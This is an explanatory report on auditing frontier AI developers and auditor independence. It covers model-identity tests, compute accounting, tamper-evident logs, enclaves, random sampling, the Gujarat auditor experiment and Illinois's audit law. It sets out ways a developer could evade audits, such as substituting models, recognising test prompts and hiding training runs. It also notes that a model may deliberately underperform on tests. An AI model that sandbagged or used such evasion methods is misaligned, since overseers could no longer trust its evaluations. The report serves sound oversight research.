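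The researchers tried this on 26 services that they considered honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. They then simulated cheating by mixing in real answers from other models. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, the test caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, the test never caught the substitute at that rate, and caught it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter of the answers. One audit cost less than 16 cents in usage charges.

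These results are encouraging for checking that a company has not swapped in an entirely different model. They are less reassuring about a developer that wants to deceive a safety auditor, because it would more likely serve the same model with weaker safeguards. The substitutes in *API-TAIL* were older, smaller or unrelated models. The method also deliberately tolerates changes to a model's standing instructions, which can affect safety, because honest companies make such changes too. Finally, the auditor needs the claimed model's weights or a trustworthy way to run calculations on them, and frontier developers seldom allow either.

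Cai and colleagues point out that a company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software responded to the published pattern of speeds. Fresh, varied prompts reduce this risk. No set of prompts will help with a model that the company uses only internally, because customers can't reach it.

### Accounting for computing power

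Auditors might find a hidden model by tracing the computing power needed to train it. In compute accounting, the auditor starts with the company's total capacity, subtracts every declared use backed by checked records, and asks what happened to the rest.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips and the auditor examines a 90-day period. The total capacity is 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours. The figures in this example are invented.

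| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 90 |
| Serving customers | 70 |
| Experiments and smaller training runs | 30 |
| Maintenance and idle time | 16 |
| Total declared | 206 |
| Unexplained remainder | 10 |

The remainder is less than 5% of the total, but it is equivalent to about 4,600 chips running day and night for the whole period. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and a training run achieves 40% of that speed, the remainder could hold a hidden run of:

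10,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

If the company had agreed to declare every run above 10^25 operations, the auditor could not confirm that it had done so without reducing the unexplained remainder to less than about 7 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of capacity. For a company with ten times as many chips, the same number of chip-hours would be 0.32% of capacity. The accounts therefore have to become more precise as companies grow, even if the reporting threshold stays the same.

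A dishonest company would also try to leave no chip-hours unexplained. It could exaggerate a legitimate use, for instance by reporting 70 million chip-hours for serving customers when the true figure was 63 million. The hidden 7 million would be enough for another run of about 10^25 operations. The auditor could compare the claim with customer bills and electricity records, but both would have to be accurate to within a few percent. The company could also rent chips elsewhere under another name, which would keep them out of the total.

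Smaller runs are almost impossible to detect with this method. Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning might take 10,000 chip-hours, or about 0.005% of the total in the example. Compute accounting is therefore better suited to finding a secret new model than a dangerous variant of an existing one. Brundage and colleagues say that compute accounting is technically difficult to do well, and they expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take most claims about computing on trust.

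### Logs and chips that are hard to falsify

The accounts are only as reliable as the logs behind them, and a company that controls its own logs can rewrite them. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable. Each new entry includes a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and breaks the match with every later one. If the auditor keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, the company can't replace the whole log undetected either.

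A tamper-evident log provides evidence that nobody has altered a record since it was entered, but the record can be false from the start. An employee might label a secret training run "customer support experiment", and the log would preserve that label. The company could also run the job on a machine that doesn't write to the log.

Hardware attestation deals with part of this problem by having the chip report what software it has loaded. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software with a secret key that the chip's owner can't extract. An auditor who knows the fingerprint of the approved logging software can then check that a machine is running it.

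Hardware attestation moves the auditor's trust from the developer to the chip maker. Researchers have found ways to attack chips that support it. Some of these attacks exploit physical access, which a frontier developer has because the machines are in its own buildings. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Even perfect attestation covers only the machines the auditor knows about, so the auditor also needs an inventory of the company's chips.

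### Audits inside secure enclaves

A secure enclave can prove which model an auditor tested, while hiding the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a small working version in *Attestable Audits*. The enclave starts from published software, and the chip signs a fingerprint of that software so both sides can check it. The developer then sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result tied to fingerprints of the model and test. If customers later use the model inside an enclave too, each answer can come with proof that the audited model produced it.

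In principle, fingerprinting a model's weights is a much stronger check than a statistical identity test. The fingerprint must match exactly, so a slightly altered model could not pass as the original.

The method still had far to go in 2025. Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model by quantising it so that it would fit into the enclave. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. It produced fewer than two tokens a second instead of 202, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much.

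Most of the extra cost came from running the model on general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on graphics processors could reduce the cost to about five times the normal price. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem for an audit, because a developer could truthfully prove that a compressed model had passed a dangerous-capability test while releasing the more capable original. The standard would have to require tests on the version that customers or employees use.

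Both parties also have to trust the enclave's manufacturer, in this case Amazon. They could run the audit on several manufacturers' hardware and compare the results, but then a flaw in any one enclave could leak the developer's weights or the auditor's questions. An enclave can't improve a bad test. A model that deliberately underperforms will still do so inside an enclave, and the result will carry a valid signature.

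Developers have begun to try the idea. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tested its software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on enclaves in Nvidia's H100 chips, though only with small systems not in commercial use.

### Random samples of records

Auditors can make lying riskier simply by picking records at random from a complete list. A company that knows which records the auditor will read only has to falsify those, but with random selection it has to make every record convincing. The company should hand over the list, or at least a cryptographic hash of it, before the auditor draws the sample, so that it can't remove an embarrassing record afterwards.

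A random sample gives a good estimate of how common a problem is but can easily miss a rare one. Suppose five of 10,000 records are false. An auditor who reads 300 has about a 14% chance of seeing any of the five, and would have to read roughly 4,500 to raise the chance to 95%.

The auditor can improve these odds by giving larger jobs a greater chance of selection. In the earlier example, the company might disguise a hidden run of 10 million chip-hours as one of its experiments, which total 30 million. If the auditor samples chip-hours at random instead of jobs, each draw has a one-in-three chance of selecting the hidden run, and five draws have an 87% chance of selecting it at least once. The auditor would then compare the job's code and data with its label, and might ask the company to repeat part of the run.

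At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to repeat a sample of the company's own safety tests. This could expose a company that reported only its best results, but it can't reveal a test or training run that the company didn't disclose.

### Employees who know

A large deception usually needs many people. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, people at Volkswagen met and disagreed about the cheating before the cars went on sale, and in 2012 engineers explained the software to managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. An engineer willing to speak to regulators could have quickly told them what they spent more than 18 months trying to learn.

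Private interviews let auditors hear from such people. The auditor should choose whom to interview, since a company with something to hide will offer its most loyal or least informed employees. Useful questions are specific ones that people on different teams can answer separately, such as which models they used last week and who can switch off the filters. To give matching false answers, employees would have to agree on many small details, and the auditor can also compare their answers with the logs.

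Employees may still stay silent because they fear for their jobs, own shares in the company or have signed strict confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level of assurance, bounties for reporting theft or computing power missing from the accounts. Protection is hard to guarantee when only five or six people know about a project, because managers can guess who talked. An auditor can make the source harder to identify by asking for a broad set of records that includes the relevant one.

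An auditor still has to investigate an employee's tip, because the employee could be mistaken or angry with the company, and the developer should have a chance to respond. But with a tip, the auditor knows which of 10,000 records to open, and tips are perhaps the only method here that could reveal a small fine-tuning run on an undeclared machine.

### When the developer refuses

Each of these checks gives a dishonest developer a reason to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the company. They cite two financial auditing standards as precedents, ISA 705 and AS 3105. Under these, an accountant who can't obtain enough evidence either qualifies their opinion on the accounts, stating what it does not cover, or declines to give one, depending on how much the missing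 evidence could matter.

That is milder than declaring the accounts false. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding a dangerous model, and that a guilty company would refuse a certain request 80% of the time and an innocent company 20%. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt to about 17%, which is a good reason to withhold a pass but too low to justify announcing that the company is cheating.

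A refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt if companies knew that refusing meant failing the audit. Innocent companies might then refuse only 5% of the time, and under the same assumptions a refusal would raise the chance of guilt to about 46%. Clear rules and secure ways to share secrets would therefore help honest companies distinguish themselves from dishonest ones.

Some refusals are justified, for example when the law forbids sharing certain personal data. Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to arbitrate disputes over refusals. The rule should also cover unhelpful answers. Volkswagen gave regulators plenty of unhelpful material, and a developer could do the same for months while its model stayed on sale. If a developer hasn't explained a serious discrepancy by an agreed date, the auditor should treat the related claim as unproven.

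### What auditors can use now

| Check | Usable now | Still research or untried |
|---|---|---|
| Model-identity tests | Detecting many substitutions, if the auditor can run the claimed model | Reliably detecting small changes to a frontier model |
| Compute accounting | Rough totals that rely partly on the company's records | Totals precise enough to rule out a large hidden run |
| Tamper-evident logs | Protecting selected records | Covering all of a developer's infrastructure |
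| Hardware attestation | Checking the software on individual machines | Ruling out tampering across whole data centres |
| Enclave audits | Tests of small models | Routine tests of frontier models |
| Random sampling | Checking records on a list supplied by the company | Proving that the list is complete |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Private interviews and confidential channels | Bounties for reporting hidden computing |
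| Adverse inference | Withholding a favourable conclusion | Rules for disputed refusals in AI audits |

The checks in the middle column work better together. To hide a large training run from an auditor who uses all of them, a developer has to falsify its accounting of computing use, disguise the job in the logs, escape detection in a random sample and keep everyone involved quiet. Most of these checks could be written into an audit contract today, although nobody has shown that they would catch a determined developer.

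In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if developers, governments and donors soon invested heavily in the technology. They called both dates uncertain. Until then, an auditor can report finding no sign of deception but can't rule it out.

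## Who appoints, pays and can silence the auditor

An auditor who finds a serious problem must still be willing to report it. The company under audit often chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire them again. Such an auditor can produce a weak report without lying. If a model breaks into a practice network in three of ten attempts, one auditor might write that it "can break into networks without human help" and another that it "showed some ability under favourable conditions", and both would be accurate. The auditor also decides whether the finding belongs in the summary or an appendix, when to accept the developer's explanation, and whether to argue for one more test. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to make these choices in the developer's favour.

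A developer that can choose among several auditors will probably return to the ones that caused it the least trouble. The others will lose business until they become more lenient, even if the developer never asks them to.

### Evaluators who take no money

Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could survive offending a developer. But it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

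METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were holding back.

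For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it attributes both choices partly to its need for good relationships. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, which it stands by. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements.

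The option to leave silently seems the most serious of these concessions, because a company with bad results would have had the most reason to use it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

Concern for the public can also make evaluators gentler. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, and The Indian Express reports that they worried about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An evaluator who believes that outside scrutiny prevents disasters may sincerely conclude that a milder report will do more good than a harsh one that ends the arrangement, but the milder report still benefits the developer.

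Nobody seems to have measured how much these pressures change the findings of AI audits. The best evidence on the effect of removing such pressures comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way to appoint and pay pollution auditors in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution.

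The system had several safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

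The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half of them under the usual system and changed four things for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
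3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups. The clearest example is particulate matter, or fine particles in the air. Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit keeps a plant out of trouble and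 looks less suspicious than a very low one.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangements cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors under the new arrangements still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the re-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more pollution when the central fund paid them than when the plants did, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

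About six months after the last audits, the plants with the new arrangements were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Those readings were probably genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

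The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which stayed above the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. These penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which the regulator had done to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

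Because the four changes came together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. There was also tentative evidence that auditors whose work had recently been re-checked became more accurate, even at plants under the usual system. In 2015, the state's regulator reformed its audits and required random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

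### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's experience suggests that neither choosing reputable auditors nor setting professional rules is enough by itself. The same firm can be honest under one set of terms and dishonest under another. The old system already required qualifications, limited repeat business and threatened auditors with the loss of their certificates, but hardly anyone checked their work. The plants cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, so a truthful AI audit might change much less if nobody has the power to act on it.

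AI audits would be harder to re-check. An engineering college can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings. A second evaluator could repeat the practice break-ins if the developer had kept the same version of the model and its settings. But much of a frontier audit consists of judgments, such as whether a safety case is convincing, and nobody has a correct answer to score them against. A second auditor could review the reasoning and publish any disagreement, though that alone wouldn't show which auditor had been lenient.

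There are also far fewer AI developers and auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so re-checking 20% of audits covered many auditors every season. At that rate, an AI auditor that did two audits a year would face a re-check about once every two and a half years. Repeating a random fifth of the tests in every audit would make more sense.

Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable, but a specialist in biological weapons can't stand in for a specialist in network security. A state could still choose at random among the organisations qualified for each part of an audit, but only in fields with more than one such organisation.

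The biggest difference between Gujarat's audits and those of frontier AI developers is access. Gujarat's plants were legally required to have an audit and risked closure if they submitted none, although roughly three in ten still didn't submit one. Frontier developers mostly let evaluators in by choice. Even if a central fund paid METR's costs, METR would still need Anthropic to grant it access. A legal right of access would probably make evaluators like METR more independent than a new source of money would.

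Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. But finance, with far richer clients and better-known auditors, has had similar trouble.

### Rating agencies and accountants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and sold them to investors. Credit-rating agencies graded the safety of each bundle, and the bank selling it paid for the grade. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts that if an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade of AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. He adds that an agency that refused to inflate its grades would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten its survival.

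Research that Duflo and colleagues cite supports this account. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these bundles more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, which suggests that the agency had better information than its ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

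In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that they would charge for their ratings upfront. This made it harder for a bank to pay only if it liked the rating, but the bank could still choose a different agency next time.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 amid a huge accounting fraud, clients abandoned its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2002 Congress created a nonprofit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Other reforms limited the consulting and similar services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

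Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors, and they still do. A proposal to make companies change auditors regularly failed even though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified for it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would make leniency riskier by inspecting auditors' work, and it could revoke their accreditation. But Scholl points out that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty punishing auditors severely if only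 two or three organisations could audit a frontier developer.

### A market of licensed verifiers

Some proposals would use competition between auditors to improve AI safety. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described such a system in 2023, and Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has promoted a similar one. As Scholl summarises these proposals, the government sets standards for outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk, then licenses private verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that volunteer to be checked and obtain a certificate receive some protection from lawsuits. A verifier can lose its licence if its clients fail to meet the standards.

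The attraction is that elected officials would decide how much safety the public wants, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Freedman hopes this would insulate technical facts from the "coercive choices" of politics. Verifiers would also compete to develop better tests, which might take a government department years. An article in Fortune (2026) makes a related case for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. It argues that demand for verification would draw engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers into a new field, at a time when most safety expertise is inside the AI companies.

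Scholl thinks that if developers choose their verifiers, this market would reward verifiers for being fast, cheap and no stricter than the government demands. Customers may not push for stricter checks. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could lose the building, but much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it. Some customers might even see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer was concentrating on useful features.

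He also thinks the two proposals differ in how a verifier could punish a developer. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the verifier could penalise the developer without losing it as a client. Fathom's version lacks such penalties, so the verifier would have to give up revenue.

Supporters can reply that a bad verifier would lose its licence, while the rating agencies faced no comparable threat. That threat works for harms common enough to count, but for rare disasters the government might wait a very long time for evidence. Suppose careful verification left a 1% chance of a disaster each year and lenient verification left a 3% chance. After five years, the careful verifier would have a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one an 86% chance, so the government could hardly tell them apart by their records. The licensing body would have to inspect the verifiers' work directly.

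Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The second year in Gujarat suggests a way to reward good work without letting developers choose their verifier. Plants had no say in which auditor they got, but auditors could earn up to 50% more by being accurate. An AI regulator could give more or better-paid work to verifiers whose tests found problems that others had missed. This would need a reliable measure of quality, which is much easier to get for pollution than for AI.

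The two sides may be closer than they seem. Hadfield was one of four experts on a panel that advised California's governor in November 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the panel recommended licences that the state could revoke if an auditor lacked independence or expertise, and suggested that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them. Assigning auditors would keep the licensed specialists and remove the part of the market that Scholl objects to most.

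He is right, though, that no arrangement keeps politics out entirely. He notes that political fights over vaccines continue even though vaccines are safe. A government that assigned auditors could choose lenient ones to help a local company, or hostile ones to punish a company it disliked. Selecting auditors at random from a published list would make both harder.

### Control over publication

Auditors who are willing to criticise a developer still need permission to publish their findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.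 By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in talks with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until it had a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

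Anthropic's caution about new evaluators is understandable, because an inexperienced one might misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But new evaluators also have the most to gain from pleasing the company and the least reputation to support them in a dispute. A right to correct factual errors would let the company address misread results without controlling the conclusions.

Redactions can amount to a veto if the definition of confidential information is broad enough. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The developer usually decides what counts as confidential, even when the information bears on the risk. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one says so.

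The Hugging Face investigation shows how this works under fairly good conditions. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. That may be a fair account, but a report's emphasis affects how worried its readers are, and they can't compare the published version with the draft.

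Evaluators can make redactions less damaging by describing them. After METR evaluated GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what was missing, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of it had affected the conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR published a standard statement on whether it had removed anything important. It decided for itself what counted as important, and it removed some supporting details without specifically noting them.

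On 14 October, METR proposed terms for the whole industry that asked developers to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Under the agreement Anthropic announced the next day, METR can publicly question a redaction but can't reveal the withheld information.

### The evaluators' letter

Evaluators had already set out their own conditions in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. More than 200 people eventually signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. It asks all frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators on at least these terms:

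1. Companies rely on evaluators that they don't own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. The evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with employees.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
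4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators can count on funding even after such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The exceptions protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Giving auditors direct access to the board is a useful addition to the usual demands, because directors can overrule managers who want to release a model and can read unredacted findings that the public can't see. This would help most at a company whose directors are independent of its managers.

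The letter still lets each company choose its evaluators, and it doesn't forbid the company from paying them. Even with a flat fee, a company could base its decision to renew the contract on this year's findings. The fourth condition recognises this problem but doesn't specify who would supply the money. "Intellectual property" is also a broad ground for redaction, and the letter names nobody to settle disputes over it. An independent referee who could read the full report would help. AI Evaluator Forum describes its list as incomplete and wants such conditions codified and enforced.

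### Comparing the remedies

Several remedies would make auditors more independent, but they address different pressures.

| Remedy | Supporters | Pressure it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists; Anthropic | Fear of losing the developer's fees | The developer may still choose the auditor and limit access |
| Assignment by the state | California's expert panel, as an option to consider | Competition to be the most lenient | Political influence over the choice |
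| Cooling-off periods | Brundage and colleagues | Hope of a job with the developer, or loyalty to a former employer | The auditor's wish for repeat work |
| Revocable licences | California's expert panel; Brundage and colleagues | Confidence that leniency carries no risk | Leniency that nobody detects |
| Several auditors at once | AI Evaluator Forum | One auditor's power to bury a problem | A shared fear of losing access |

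Pooling the funding for audits and assigning auditors to developers work best together. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, so that AI audits don't repeat the mistakes of the rating agencies. But if developers could still choose their auditors, they would direct the fund's money to lenient ones. If auditors were assigned but their fees weren't fixed, a developer could reward a friendly auditor with a generous payment.

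A cooling-off period stops people from moving straight from a developer to its auditor, and Brundage and colleagues would apply it in the other direction too. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic soon may not want to embarrass it, and a recent employee may go easy on friends there or still own shares in the company. The rule doesn't remove an auditing organisation's own incentive to please developers so that they invite it back.

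Using several auditors helps if they are independent. One may play down a finding that another reports prominently, and each auditor knows that readers will compare their reports. But if they all need the same developer's goodwill, they may all soften the same finding. Using several auditors also puts more demands on the developer's staff.

The strongest combination would probably be a legal right of access, a common fund to pay auditors, assignment of auditors from a licensed list, and surprise re-checks of their work. Most current voluntary agreements have none of these. Without waiting for a law, a company could let a neutral body choose its evaluators, and could commit several years of funding in advance, whatever the evaluators find.

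### Are there enough auditors?

There are not yet enough qualified auditors for independent audits to work well. Illinois will require the largest developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, but the law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. James and Chase Malackowski point out this gap in an opinion article in The Korea Times, though they run an AI assurance company and would benefit from a new profession.

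The large accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but will have to bring in experts on frontier models. Specialist evaluators understand the models, but they mostly test them rather than certify that a company has followed its rules. The Malackowskis add that many of these evaluators have research relationships with the developers and might therefore fail the law's independence test. That would depend on whether the relationship involves a shared financial interest, which the law forbids.

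A full audit also needs more kinds of expertise than most organisations have. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and recommend studying the incentives inside the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors, and propose an accreditation programme with different levels and specialities.

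The number of people needed is small in absolute terms. If eight developers each needed a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, that would take 48 people, or 96 with two independent teams at each developer. Six is probably too few for one developer, so the real need could be several times higher. METR's fundraising suggests that money is not the main obstacle, at least for the best-known evaluator. It is harder to find people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the engineers who build them, but who don't work for a developer, haven't just left one and aren't hoping to join one.

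Strict independence rules would make this shortage worse at first. Banning people from auditing any frontier developer for two years after they leave one would exclude many of those who know best where problems are hidden. A narrower rule could bar them only from auditing their former employer and require them to sell any shares in AI companies. Former OpenAI engineers could then audit Anthropic or Google, though someone would have to check for bias against the audited company as well as in its favour.

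## Laws that require or certify audits, and the penalties behind them

An honest auditor with good access still needs someone to act on the findings. Illinois will require audits from 2028, California regulates the auditors, the European Union combines a law with a voluntary code, and six American companies have signed a White House pledge. These four arrangements differ widely in what a frontier developer loses after a bad audit result.

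| Instrument | Who is covered | What the auditor examines | What the auditor may see | Who gets the report | Largest fine for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks | All "reasonably necessary" materials | The developer; the public and the state with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
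| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks | "Appropriate" access, or whatever the European Commission demands | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
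| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | None |

### Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which requires annual audits of some AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, California and New York law have no equivalent requirement. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company below the revenue threshold would not need an audit, even if its model were dangerous.

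The auditor checks compliance with only one section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the one on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). In the enrolled text, that section requires each large developer to publish a framework on ten subjects and to follow it. The subjects include the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of its internal risks.

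The law lists subjects but sets no thresholds, so the auditor will mostly hold the company to its own promises. The company can change those promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The auditor has a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. This is a stronger right to outside-the-box access than voluntary evaluators have. But the law does not mention access to the model or interviews with staff, so an auditor could probably complete the audit without running any tests. An auditor could argue that the model counts as "materials", but the developer could disagree.

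The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the responsible managers real power. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but must state what kind of material it removed and why.

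State officials also get the redacted copy, and the law lets the developer redact the report even if officials ask to see the original. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model's hacking skills with the filters off before release. In March 2028, the company is running late and releases a new model after testing it only with the filters on. The auditor discovers this in October and delivers the report in November. The company publishes a redacted version in December, when the model has been on sale for nine months. The law doesn't oblige the company to withdraw the model, run the missing tests or follow the auditor's recommendations.

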